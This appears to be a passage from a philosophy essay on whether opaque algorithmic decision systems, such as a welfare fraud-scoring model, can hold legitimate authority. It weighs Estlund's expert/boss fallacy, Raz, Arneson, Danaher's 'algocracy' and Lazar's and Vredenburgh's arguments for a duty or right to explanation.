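Defenders of the system can reply that people could choose what to predict and decide how bad each mistake is. The system would supply only a probability, so it wouldn't need to have the right values. Weather forecasting already works this way. A café owner and a farmer can use the same forecast but act at different probabilities.

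The arrangement works best when people agree on what they want to predict, can later check whether it happened, and have only a few options whose losses they can compare in advance. The system also has to report probabilities that match how often the event occurs. If it reports only "stop" or "pay", someone else has already chosen the probability at which the verdict changes.

If developers train a system to copy past decisions, its output mixes predictions with the value judgements behind those decisions. Suppose caseworkers used to stop claims from lone parents at a lower probability of fraud than claims from couples. A model trained on their decisions would learn to treat lone parents more harshly. Nobody could tell from its output whether the caseworkers had thought lone parents more likely to commit fraud or had minded less about wrongly stopping their claims. An office that wants to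 set its own values has to train the model on what investigators found, preferably in a random sample of claims.

Values can also affect which prediction counts as best. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, argues that any method of combining experts' opinions depends on value judgements hidden in the choice of a scoring rule, the formula that grades their probabilities. Suppose 95 out of 100 suspicious claims turn out to be fraudulent. One model gave each claim a 99 per cent chance of fraud, and another gave each a 90 per cent chance. The first model has the lower squared error, but the second does better under the logarithmic rule, another standard measure, because that rule penalises confident mistakes more heavily. An office that stops payments without further checks when the predicted chance of fraud is 99 per cent has good reason to care about those mistakes.

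The reply could still work. If one model is better on every reasonable measure, the choice of measure doesn't matter, and if the measures disagree, the office can choose the one that suits its decision. To make these comparisons, the office needs the models' scores as well as their verdicts. Accuracy also doesn't determine who has the right to set the values.

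## Does knowing better give a right to decide for others?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing what should be done does not by itself give anyone the right to make others do it. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at telling which. But he replies to an expert who claims the right to rule on these grounds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowledge to power the *expert/boss fallacy*. The "trust the system" argument seems to commit this fallacy when it moves from step 4, that people should act on the system's judgement, to step 5, that its verdicts may bind them.

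Sensible people let doctors decide because doctors know more, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however sure she is that the operation will work. Most people have never consented to their government, so its power needs some other basis.

Consent is also a poor justification for the benefits office's fraud model. Stone and Mittelstadt point out in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) that consent has to be informed and voluntary. A claimant can't agree to a system she has never heard of, and if she needs the money to pay her rent, she can't reasonably refuse to let the office process her claim. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent works only where the stakes are low or people have a real alternative.

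Estlund distinguishes a state's legitimacy from its authority. The state acts *legitimately* in enforcing a law or decision if the process that produced it makes enforcement morally permissible. The state has *authority* if its commands give people a moral duty to obey. Suppose the office orders a claimant to repay £600. It might be entitled to deduct the money from her future payments even if she would do nothing wrong by not sending it herself.

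### The argument for epistocracy

Rule by those who know more is called *epistocracy*. Estlund breaks the case for it into three claims:

1. There are correct standards for judging political decisions, and they don't depend on the procedure that produced the decisions.
2. A relatively small number of people know those standards better than everyone else.
3. Their better knowledge justifies their having authority over others.

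Many defenders of democracy reject the first claim, often because they fear that if there are right answers, somebody will claim the power to impose them. Estlund thinks rejecting it gives up too much. People who campaign against a discriminatory law believe it is unjust whatever the legislature decides, and their campaign makes little sense without independent standards. Fairness alone cannot explain the value of democracy either. Tossing a coin between two policies treats everyone equally, because nobody can affect the result, and it is much cheaper than an election. If people would still rather vote, it is probably because they expect voters to choose better than a coin.

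He also grants the second claim, which requires only that some people know more than others, not that anyone is infallible. This claim is compatible with moral equality, because people can deserve equal respect without being equally wise. He rejects the third claim.

### Whose acceptance matters?

Estlund holds that nobody has legitimate power to coerce others without a justification that all *qualified* points of view could accept. He doesn't require everyone's actual agreement, because that would give a veto to people who believe their race should rule. He disqualifies such views but leaves open exactly which others to disqualify. He uses the word "qualified" to avoid misleading associations with John Rawls's term "reasonable" (Estlund 2009).

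A view can be qualified and still be mistaken. If Catholic doctrine were true and the pope knew what God wants, atheists would be wrong about religion, but Estlund thinks the state still may not coerce them on the basis of that doctrine. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound, he applied the same reasoning to economists. Even if they know best which laws would make a country richer, other citizens might reasonably suspect that economists share some bias that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers can adjust for income, race and sex, but they learned to do so only after noticing those biases. Estlund therefore doubts that any group's claim to superior political wisdom could pass his test.

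Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy is right. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate, but denied that knowing best makes a boss legitimate.

Estlund answers more fully in his book. Under majority rule, people who lose one vote may win the next. If only the educated can vote, everyone else is permanently under their rule, and this additional inequality needs its own justification. Majority rule has to pass the test as well, and Estlund compares it to a jury trial. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, as long as the trial was properly conducted. It wouldn't bind him if the jurors had tossed a coin, so its authority depends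 partly on trials tending to reach the truth. On this view, accuracy is part of what justifies power, but people also have to be able to accept the procedure. A less accurate procedure that passes this test therefore takes priority over a more accurate one that fails it.

Jason Brennan, whose competence principle came up earlier, tries to avoid the fallacy. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan agrees that a nutritionist may not force anyone to follow a diet. He argues that incompetent people should not have power over others, without claiming that competent people should. If caseworkers wrongly stopped one honest claim in five, claimants could object to the caseworkers' power without saying who ought to have it instead. Their objection would be a good reason to change how the office works. But somebody or something would still have to decide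 the claims, and Estlund's question applies to the replacement too.

### Does the objection apply to a fraud model?

Estlund's doubts concern political wisdom, which is hard to test, but an office can check a fraud model against a random audit. If the model judges 900 of 1,000 claims correctly and the caseworkers judge 700 correctly, a person who insists that the caseworkers are more accurate may be ignoring the evidence. If the audit was sound and the evidence is public, it would be strange for that person's opinion to block the use of the model.

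The audit can't settle what the score threshold should be. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss the equivalent choice in predicting reoffending, where a court has to weigh jailing harmless people against releasing dangerous ones. Reasonable people disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what jail does to a person's job, health and family. They disagree in the same way about stopping a family's income. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.5 is therefore making a decision that her skill in statistics gives her no special right to make.

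The office could base its right to decide on the law instead. An elected legislature gave the office the power to stop payments, and the office may choose its tools as it chooses its staff. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can produce rule by the more knowledgeable without facing the usual objections to epistocracy. If so, a legislature can rely on experts and their programs without giving experts a right to rule.

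This defence covers only what the legislature authorised. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that automation often gives power to people nobody authorised. When courts adopted COMPAS, its maker gained some influence over whom they detained, which had previously been up to the state. The benefits office would have the same problem if a vendor chose the threshold. It could solve this by setting the threshold itself and publishing its reasons, even if nobody could explain how the model produced a score.

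### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose track-record argument Zagzebski adapted for beliefs, thought knowledge can give a kind of authority. On his *service conception*, a person or institution has authority over you on some matter if you would follow your own reasons better by obeying it than by deciding for yourself. These reasons can include unselfish ones, such as a duty to pay your fair share of tax. The authority's instruction then replaces your reasoning about what to do, much as preemption replaces your reasons for a belief.

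Suppose a self-employed claimant has to report her income every month under complicated rules about expenses. She wants to claim exactly what she is owed, as she should. She gets the right amount in 7 months out of 12 when she works it out herself, and in 11 when she enters her receipts into the office's program and follows its instructions. On Raz's view, this gives her a duty to use the program's figure, even in a month when her own calculation gives a different one.

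The duty varies from person to person. In Raz's example, an expert on drugs may not be bound by the government's judgement about which drugs are safe, although other people are. Similarly, a claimant who used to train the office's staff may calculate her income more accurately than the program does. If so, the program has no authority over her on this subject.

Raz added two conditions. One, the independence condition, limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for yourself. A program might predict which partner would make someone happiest, but people have good reason to choose a partner themselves, even if they choose badly. The office may need to know whether a claimant lives with someone, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide who she lives with.

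The other condition is that you must be able to form a reliable belief that the authority is sound, because otherwise obeying the right one would just be luck. The claimant doesn't have to understand the program's calculations, but she needs trustworthy evidence that it gets them right, such as a public audit. Raz's view therefore permits an authority whose methods nobody can follow, but only if people have a way to establish that it is reliable.

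The fraud model fits the service conception badly. It doesn't help the claimant act on her own reasons, because it gives her no instruction to follow and she usually knows whether she lied. If an honest claimant deferred to it and withdrew her claim, she would follow her own reasons less well. The caseworker, by contrast, has a duty in her job to pay honest claims and stop fraudulent ones, and she may do both better by following the model. So the service conception could give the model authority over the staff but not over the public.

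A defender might reply that the claimant has other reasons to accept the office's decisions. She benefits from a scheme that can't work if all claimants have the final say on their own claims, so she may have a duty to comply with a mistaken ruling while she appeals. The model's accuracy adds to the case for obeying, but this duty comes mostly from the need for a common decision and would apply just as well to a reasonably fair human office.

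Stone and Mittelstadt, who include Raz among those who base legitimacy on results, object that someone can be better at a decision without being entitled to make it. Suppose you are an excellent investor and your friend wastes her money. You would manage her finances better, but you have no right to take over her bank account. Raz could answer that his independence condition protects running your own life, among other things. Still, his account better explains why a person should listen to an authority than why the authority may use force on someone who doesn't.

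### Arneson and justification by results

The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that results alone justify political power. In his view, nobody has a basic right to power over other people, including voters, whose choices can send others to prison or cut off their income. He compares democracy to a hammer, which is valuable for what people can do with it. If another system would protect people's rights and interests better in the long run, that system would be justified instead.

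This gives Arneson a reply to the example of the friend. The friend is managing her own life, whereas a caseworker makes decisions about other people's lives. If the office gives those decisions to a program, the caseworker loses a power that she held only for the benefit of the claimants and the public. The question "what makes you boss?" has more force when an expert would take over a person's own affairs than when one boss would replace another.

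However, results include more than accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. Caseworkers stop 2,000 honest claims and miss 600 fraudulent ones, while the model stops 1,000 honest claims and misses 300. The model makes fewer errors of both kinds. But the caseworkers give reasons that claimants can answer, so 1,500 of the 2,000 honest claimants soon win their appeals, leaving 500 wrongly stopped. Only 200 of the model's 1,000 win theirs, because nobody can tell them what to contest, and 800 remain wrongly stopped.

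| | Caseworkers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims stopped at first | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims still stopped after appeals | 500 | 800 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 600 | 300 |

If an honest claim that stays stopped is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the caseworkers' mistakes add up to a loss of 2,600 and the model's to 3,500. This leaves out the harm to people who eventually win their appeals, which counts in the model's favour. On Arneson's view, opacity matters here because it makes appeals fail. If people could win justified appeals without an explanation of the score, he would have no further reason to object to the model.

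Stone and Mittelstadt think people can still have a moral complaint when the results are good. Apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its laws against murder, but this didn't give the regime a right to rule. An act can be justified, all things considered, even if the person doing it has no proper claim to the power they are using. Arneson might reply that the regime had no such claim because its overall results were terrible.

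His view deals less well with disagreement about what counts as a good result. It provides a standard for judging the benefits office, but people will disagree about whether the office meets it. If the office makes that judgement itself, claimants again have to take its word.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher takes a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both results and procedures matter. If only results mattered, a court could justify torturing witnesses by showing that torture made its verdicts more accurate. A government could likewise justify a disastrous policy by showing that it had consulted everyone respectfully, if procedures were all that mattered. The line between the two is also blurred, because a witness's suffering could be classed as part of the procedure or as one of its results, but on the mixed view it counts either way.

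Danaher models his argument on Estlund's, but he points out that epistocracy doesn't need a permanent ruling class. A society moves towards it whenever it gives decisions to a group because that group knows better, even on one subject or for a short time. Governments may adopt algorithms for the same reason. After setting out the case for epistocracy (premises 1 to 4), Danaher adds his own argument about participation and understanding. He argues that legitimacy requires both (premise 5), that growing reliance on algorithms limits both (premise 6), and that this reliance therefore threatens legitimacy (premise 7).

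The threat can grow without anyone choosing it. An office might begin with a short checklist that any claimant could follow, replace it with a model that catches more fraud, and later feed the model's scores into another program that sets the order of investigations. Each change could be sensible, but by the end nobody can follow the whole process.

A claimant should be able to criticise the model's use of a factor such as the second address, but premise 5 doesn't require her to know how each number in the model changes her score.

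The writer Evgeny Morozov has called the constraints of such systems "invisible barbed wire" and wants people to resist and even sabotage the systems. Danaher doubts that people can, because the technology is already widespread and often hard to notice. He also doubts that they should, because algorithms can help tax agencies, perhaps reduce bias, and balance the supply of renewable electricity. Since he holds a mixed view, he has to weigh these benefits against the loss of participation and understanding, so his argument doesn't show that every opaque system is illegitimate.

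### Could people keep the systems and still take part?

The obvious compromise is to have a person review the algorithm's decisions, but Danaher thinks this fails if the reviewer can't understand the system either. A law could limit governments to systems that people can interpret, at some possible cost in accuracy, but most citizens would still need experts to interpret them. Courts would depend on the same experts. He concludes that human review would probably replace the threat of algocracy with that of epistocracy.

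This conclusion seems too strong, because helping someone understand a decision is different from having the power to make it. A welfare adviser doesn't rule over a claimant by explaining a letter to her, and the claimant can go to another adviser if she distrusts the first. Danaher accepts that societies already rely on experts in this way, but thinks they should overcome this compromise if they can. He worries that large datasets will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. That is a reason to make independent advice easy to get, which is a much smaller task than making every citizen an expert.

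Danaher also considers making people better able to understand the systems. Drugs or implants that improve thinking might narrow the gap between ordinary people and experts, but a modest improvement wouldn't let anyone follow a calculation with billions of components. Another proposal is *sousveillance*, in which citizens record officials just as officials record them. A recording could prove what a caseworker said, but it wouldn't explain the algorithm's score.

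People could instead use their own AI assistants to interpret the government's systems. Danaher objects that users would depend on whoever built the assistants, and that governments and large companies would still control most of the data. The assistants might also encourage more deference. He points to chess teams that pair a person with a computer, where top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too ready to overrule the machine. An assistant could still help a claimant without explaining the whole model, for instance by detecting that the office has the wrong address for her.

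The most extreme option is to connect people's minds directly to the systems that govern them. Danaher considers this highly speculative, and notes that if everyone were joined to the same network, there might no longer be separate individuals whose participation needed protecting. His best hope is to combine human review with enhancement. The law would allow only systems that very able people can understand, and technology would give everyone that ability, though he doubts the technology will arrive in time.

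### Is opacity wrong in itself?

Premise 5 of Danaher's argument treats understanding as a condition of legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly calls opacity a legitimacy defect. It argues that people recognise power as rightful partly because they receive reasons they can evaluate, and that without those reasons, even accurate decisions seem arbitrary.

But people can be wrong about whether power is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. If a benefits office invented a plausible reason for every payment it stopped, claimants might find its decisions less arbitrary, but its conduct would be worse. An argument against opacity therefore needs to show that opacity wrongs people, not just that it makes them suspicious.

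Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. For example, a caseworker who conceals her reasons might be hiding a dislike of the claimant, or preventing the claimant from correcting a mistake about their address. If an audit had ruled out dislike and a proper hearing had let the claimant correct any mistakes, there would be much less to object to.

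Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant way. If so, the standards that make secretive human rulers illegitimate would apply less strongly to algorithms, and critics of algocracy would need a new argument. This is a problem for objections to government by algorithms alone, since a program can't owe anyone a hearing. It is less of a problem in the benefits office, where people chose the model and act on its scores. Those people still owe claimants a hearing, even if they let the model decide.

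Premise 6 is also open to question. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns replies to Danaher that many public systems use fairly simple methods, such as decision trees, which people can interpret. Where governments use more complicated models, he thinks methods for explaining particular outputs may make the problem smaller than it appears.

### The adviser who never explains

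Even a completely opaque system may be better than the realistic alternative, which is a human judge who gets tired, has prejudices and cares about her career. The system would be a poor replacement for an ideal judge, who would weigh the evidence perfectly and explain her verdict truthfully, but actual courts don't have ideal judges.

Suppose such a judge gets an adviser who looks at the same evidence and says whether the defendant is guilty and how confident she is, but never explains why. Independent auditors find that the judge is more accurate with the adviser's help, which seems to be an improvement. It would also be an improvement if the judge learned from experience to recognise guilt more reliably, even if she couldn't explain how. Now suppose the auditors find that the adviser is more accurate alone, so the judge defers to the adviser whenever the two disagree, and becomes exactly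 as accurate as her own unexplained skill would have made her. If people would accept verdicts based on the judge's intuition, it's hard to see why they should reject equally accurate verdicts based on the adviser's.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation from a machine but not from a person. But throughout the story, the judge has the legal right to decide and remains responsible for the verdict. If the adviser sentenced people herself, her accuracy would not make this acceptable. The story supports using opaque advice, and perhaps deferring to it, in an institution that already has the right to decide. It also assumes that the adviser is more accurate, which wasn't true of the risk tool in the Wisconsin trial.

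Comparing systems with real institutions affects premise 5 as well. Suppose a city invites all its residents to a public consultation but holds it somewhere they can reach only by helicopter. Hardly anyone could attend. Publishing a model that people need years of training to understand is not much better. Most voters have little reason to make the effort, because one vote rarely changes anything and they don't expect the model to judge them. The people it does judge often have the least time and money to study it.

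Few voters understand how governments make decisions, even when no algorithm is involved. If legitimacy required widespread understanding, hardly any government would be legitimate. More plausibly, a lack of understanding only reduces legitimacy, and large enough benefits could outweigh the loss. Some defenders of opaque systems conclude that voters have little to lose from them and that governments should concentrate on results.

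This overlooks the difference between not looking and being unable to look. Most people never attend a criminal trial, but they are still safer because a defendant's family, a reporter or a suspicious neighbour can. Most voters may never ask how the benefits office decides claims, but a woman whose payment stopped has every reason to. Other voters' lack of interest doesn't prevent her from getting an explanation, but she loses that chance if the office's own staff can't find out why her claim scored 0.91.

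## Why would people need to see how power over them is exercised?

The publicity requirement is the demand that people be able to tell whether those with power over them use it rightfully. Versions of it are much older than computers. People who apply it to opaque systems disagree about whether officials owe explanations to the person affected or to the public, and about how much those explanations must contain.

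### Kant's test and a case in Sussex

Immanuel Kant gave an early answer in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it can succeed only while it stays secret. Suppose a benefits office tells its staff to stop one payment in fifty at random, because most people who lose a month's money won't appeal. Public anger would end the policy as soon as anyone announced it, so it fails Kant's test. Surprise inspections pass because the office can announce the practice without giving the dates.

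The test can show that a policy is unjust, but passing it doesn't prove that a policy is just. Kant pointed out that a ruler with overwhelming power can be open about an unjust policy because nobody can stop it.

In 1923 the English High Court overturned a motorcyclist's conviction for dangerous driving after a collision. The clerk to the Sussex magistrates who convicted him belonged to the law firm acting against him in a claim for damages over the same collision, and had left the courtroom with them while they considered the verdict. The High Court accepted that the magistrates had not consulted the clerk, but Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, held that justice must be seen to be done. Nobody outside the room could tell whether the motorcyclist had received a fair hearing.

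### Lazar's argument

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022; revised and published in 2024), Lazar starts from the idea that power over other people always needs a justification. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. To govern is to settle, apply and enforce the rules of an institution, so social media companies govern when they decide what people may post.

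The argument has four steps:

1. Power conflicts with three values even when its holders use it well. The benefits office might wrongly cut off a claimant's income, which threatens her freedom. It makes decisions about her and she makes none about it, so they don't stand as equals. And if a few officials control what happens to everyone, the community isn't governing itself.
2. Proper limits and a proper source can answer these objections. Officials should act only within a defined area, follow rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, show people the evidence against them, and answer to those who can challenge and replace them. They should also have democratic authorisation.
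3. Neither the limits nor the authorisation work if nobody can tell whether they are in place. People can't hold an official to a rule if they have no way of finding out whether she broke it.
4. So when the stakes are high, those who govern must be able to explain how they reach their decisions and who makes them.

Lazar allows that a good enough end might justify power that falls short of this standard, but only if there is no less objectionable way to achieve that end. Even then, he thinks some wrong remains.

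The third step is Lazar's claim that publicity is part of what legitimacy and authority are. This is stronger than the claim that secrecy makes limits on power hard to enforce, which few people would deny. Lazar argues that relations between people depend partly on how those people understand them. He concludes that anyone who can't tell whether she is being treated as an equal is not being treated as one.

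This claim seems too strong. Suppose the office treats all claimants alike and posts them the records that prove it, but a flood destroys the letters to one village. The villagers can't tell how the office treats them, but it hasn't started treating them as inferiors. The claim is more convincing when officials control the information. If an office could open its records but refuses, claimants have to depend on its word, and that relationship is unequal even if the records would show nothing wrong.

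### The secret litter constables

Lazar also compares authorisation to consent. Suppose you lend a friend your car while you are abroad. If your neighbour sees a stranger drive it away, she has good reason to intervene unless you have told her about the loan or your friend can show her the keys. Consent therefore works only if it is public, and people need to be able to tell whether it is still in force. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, similarly object to treating consent as a single finished transaction, especially when businesses later use people's data for other purposes.

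In Lazar's main example, the residents of a town decide to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She really is a constable, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the town tried to give her authority over you and failed.

You can reasonably ignore her, but the explanation may simply be that she has authority and you have a good excuse for not recognising it, as you would with a police officer who had lost her badge. The difference would matter if a technician recovered the list a week later and found her name on it. A fine she issued that day might still be valid if she had authority all along, but on Lazar's view it was never valid. His view has the advantage of protecting people who couldn't have told her from a thief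 demanding money, but the example alone doesn't prove it.

Concern about who holds power has limited relevance to opaque systems. A badge and a public register would identify a constable and confirm their authority, but wouldn't explain why they singled you out. A benefits office already puts its name on its letters, and anyone can look up the law that lets it stop payments, but a claimant may still not know why it stopped theirs.

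People have more need to see how power over them is exercised when someone else has quietly taken over part of the decision. Lazar's example is online copyright. Governments generally don't hold platforms liable for pirated material if they remove it promptly, so the platforms have built algorithms to find it. They risk less by removing too much than by removing too little. Lazar thinks they are rewriting copyright law without anyone's authorisation. He wants people to be able to trace each decision to the person or company that made it, and from there back to the voters. At the benefits office, this would show whether an official or the vendor chose the threshold of 0.9.

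### The horoscope follower

Lazar uses a different example to argue that people also need to know the reasons for decisions. He imagines someone who makes every choice by following an astrologer's predictions and happens to do well. Another person makes the same choices but understands why they are right. The second person seems more in charge of her own life. Likewise, Lazar argues, a community that relies on models nobody understands is less self-governing than one that knows and endorses the reasons for its decisions.

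But the horoscope follower neither understands her choices nor has good reason to trust the astrologer. Suppose a third person follows a financial adviser whose methods she can't understand. She chose him after checking an independent audit of his results, told him how much risk she would accept, and can dismiss him. She seems much closer to the person who understands her choices than to the horoscope follower.

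A community could treat a fraud model in the same way. It would need to know what the model is for, how often it makes each kind of mistake and how to stop using it, but not how it combines a million records. The example therefore supports publicity about the decision to rely on a system more than about its calculations. This is consistent with Lazar's conclusion, which is only that relying on opaque processes makes a community less self-governing than it could be.

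### Who is owed an explanation?

Lazar thinks those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community. If a claimant committed fraud and the office was right to stop her payment, she may have no complaint as a claimant. But if the office had no authority to act or ignored the proper procedure, she has a complaint as a citizen, and so does every other citizen.

This makes the duty easier to meet. The office has to be able to explain its decisions, but it needn't send an explanation with each one. It can often explain the system as a whole, especially where each decision matters little but the total effect is large, as when a platform decides which posts to promote.

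The explanation must be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to determine whether the office is acting legitimately and with authority. Lazar doesn't expect officials to tailor it to each person, because citizens have to make some effort too. People need to know which rules the office applies, what data it relies on, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a verdict, and who is responsible. Lazar doesn't require an account of a model's inner workings.

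People need to know how a decision was made, even if it was correct. Suppose an official stops a payment because she dislikes the claimant, and the claim turns out to be fraudulent. Proof of the fraud justifies stopping the payment, but it doesn't show how the official chose whom to investigate. Lazar adds that people may need explanations most when a decision can't be justified.

A fraud office will object that publishing its methods would help people cheat. Lazar replies that the office can explain them in private to elected representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI to a parliamentary committee without telling the enemy. This protects the methods, but an ordinary citizen can no longer check for herself whether the office is acting properly, and has to trust a committee whose majority may belong to the minister's own party. The office could limit the problem by publishing its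 rules and error rates and reserving only the model's details for the committee.

### Reasons about this case

The philosopher Thomas Christiano also bases publicity on equality, but his explanation avoids the difficulty about the flooded village. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a just society advances everyone's interests equally, and that people must be able to see that it does. People disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes, and tend to misjudge the interests of those unlike themselves. An official may sincerely believe that she treats everyone equally and be wrong, so her assurance isn't enough. On this view, publicity has no value separate from equality, and some secrecy is acceptable, for example when the defendant in a trial is a child.

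Some political theorists have extended this view to courts and public agencies, whose job is to carry out what a legislature has decided. They argue that a decision is legitimate only if it serves the legislature's aims, rests on reasons that connect those aims to the facts of the case, and makes those reasons accessible to the people concerned. An explanation of the system as a whole is therefore not enough. A fraud score may not rest on such reasons, let alone make them accessible, because it reflects how closely a claim resembles other people's claims.

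They compare this to fining someone for owning a sports car because people who own sports cars often speed. A defender of the system might reply that only accuracy matters, but similarly accurate systems can differ greatly in how much control they leave people over what happens to them. Suppose that 95 per cent of the drivers of one model speed on a certain road, and that 95 per cent of the drivers a camera catches there were really speeding. Fining everyone who drives that model there would then be as accurate as fining everyone the camera catches. But a careful driver can nearly always avoid the camera's fine by slowing down, whereas she can avoid the other fine only by changing her car.

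However, not every step in a decision needs a reason. A police officer can match a driver to the photograph on a licence without being able to say how she recognised the face. If people accept this from her, they have no obvious reason to demand an explanation when a camera matches faces equally well.

These theorists conclude that an opaque system can still be legitimate if the decision to introduce it is public and reasoned, and if the bodies that hear appeals don't use such systems themselves. This is a reasonable compromise, but the appeal body needs something to review. If the office sends it only a score of 0.91, its members will have to decide the claim from the beginning.

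### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a person affected by a decision has her own right to an explanation, whatever the public needs. One of her examples is IMPACT, a rating system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers and used in deciding whom to dismiss. Its model was complex and belonged to a private company, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain their colleagues' dismissals. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

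Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what powerful people may do. Such a limit has to protect an important interest from a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives without being too burdensome. For a right to explanation, that interest is what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to influence the rules, follow them in pursuing your own goals, and challenge mistakes. It matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, whether or not they use algorithms.

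To challenge a decision or comment on a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To follow the rule, they need to know what generally produces the result they want. For example, the benefits office might say that it checks addresses because it pays couples who live together less than two single people. It might also say that claimants who report a move within two weeks rarely lose a payment. This second kind of information is hard to abuse, because anyone who acts on it is doing what the office wants.

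Evidence of unfairness may not be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer gave him a personality test and rejected him. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, realised that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't know what to make of a red score. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

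Cost is a more serious problem. An explanation simple enough for everyone may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useful only to people who can afford an expert. Writing a separate explanation for each person would be too expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should instead describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use them. After Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received letters accusing them of "failure to cooperate", whereas previously they could ring a caseworker who would tell them which signature was missing. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she suggested that everyone might have a representative to look after their data and answer such questions.

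General rules may still be a poor guide to a very complex system. In that case, Vredenburgh would allow rougher explanations for benefits such as jobs, where it is enough that all applicants understand the criteria equally well. But where an institution imposes harms or hands out things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply.

An honest claimant can follow every rule and still have her payment stopped because her form resembles those of people who lied. A defender of the fraud model could answer that claimants do know how to comply, because they only have to tell the truth. That is a good answer to people who lie, but nothing the office has told the honest claimant would have let her avoid the verdict.

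### Does medicine show that accuracy matters more?

Defenders of opaque systems often appeal to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who took neither.

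According to this argument, medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete that careful testing is a better guide than understanding. If an opaque system makes more accurate diagnoses than one that people can interpret, choosing the second will lead to more deaths.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, dispute this even within medicine. They point out that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80 per cent of cases and an opaque system is right in 95 per cent. If doctors follow the system in only half of their cases, chosen roughly at random, they will be right about 87.5 per cent of the time. Patients would be better off if doctors always followed an interpretable system that was right in 90 per cent of cases. But this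 argument depends on which system doctors will use, and it would no longer apply if they came to trust the opaque one.

Lazar accepts that a patient may sensibly choose a treatment that nobody can explain. He first replies that a country could also use this reasoning to defend a wise dictator. He then identifies three features of medicine that government often lacks: researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing.

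The benefits office lacks the third feature most clearly. It saves money whenever it stops a payment, so an honest claimant who has lost her rent can't assume that it will look hard for its mistakes. This also makes the office hard to trust. But Lazar overstates how hard it is to test decisions if he means government in general. His example is bail, where nobody can learn what a jailed defendant would have done. A benefits office can measure its errors quite well by auditing a random sample of claims, and an independent auditor could make up for some of the missing trust.

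Such an audit weakens the case for explaining the fraud model, as the medical argument implies. The two situations still differ, because a claimant can't refuse the verdict the way a patient can refuse treatment. The audit also has to be public. If the office keeps the results to itself, claimants are like patients whose doctor says a drug passed its trials but won't say who ran them.

### Could something else protect people better?

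The EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions, according to Tech Policy Press. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such moral right. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that power needs reasons the public can accept, and a right to a general explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

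In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) draws on the philosophy of explanation to argue that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult or even impossible to get from an automated system. She concludes that it would be better to judge the system by its outcomes.

The benefits office shows how far outcomes can replace explanations. Suppose its model wrongly stops 1,000 honest claims out of 100,000. A random audit of 400 claims would include about four of them, enough to alert the office to the problem, but the other 996 claimants would still be without their payments. The office could offer everyone a new hearing before an officer who hasn't seen the score. If the officer examines each claim thoroughly, she can correct the mistake without learning why the model made it. This supports Karlan and Kugelberg, because the claimant needs her payment, and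 a hearing might restore it faster than an explanation would.

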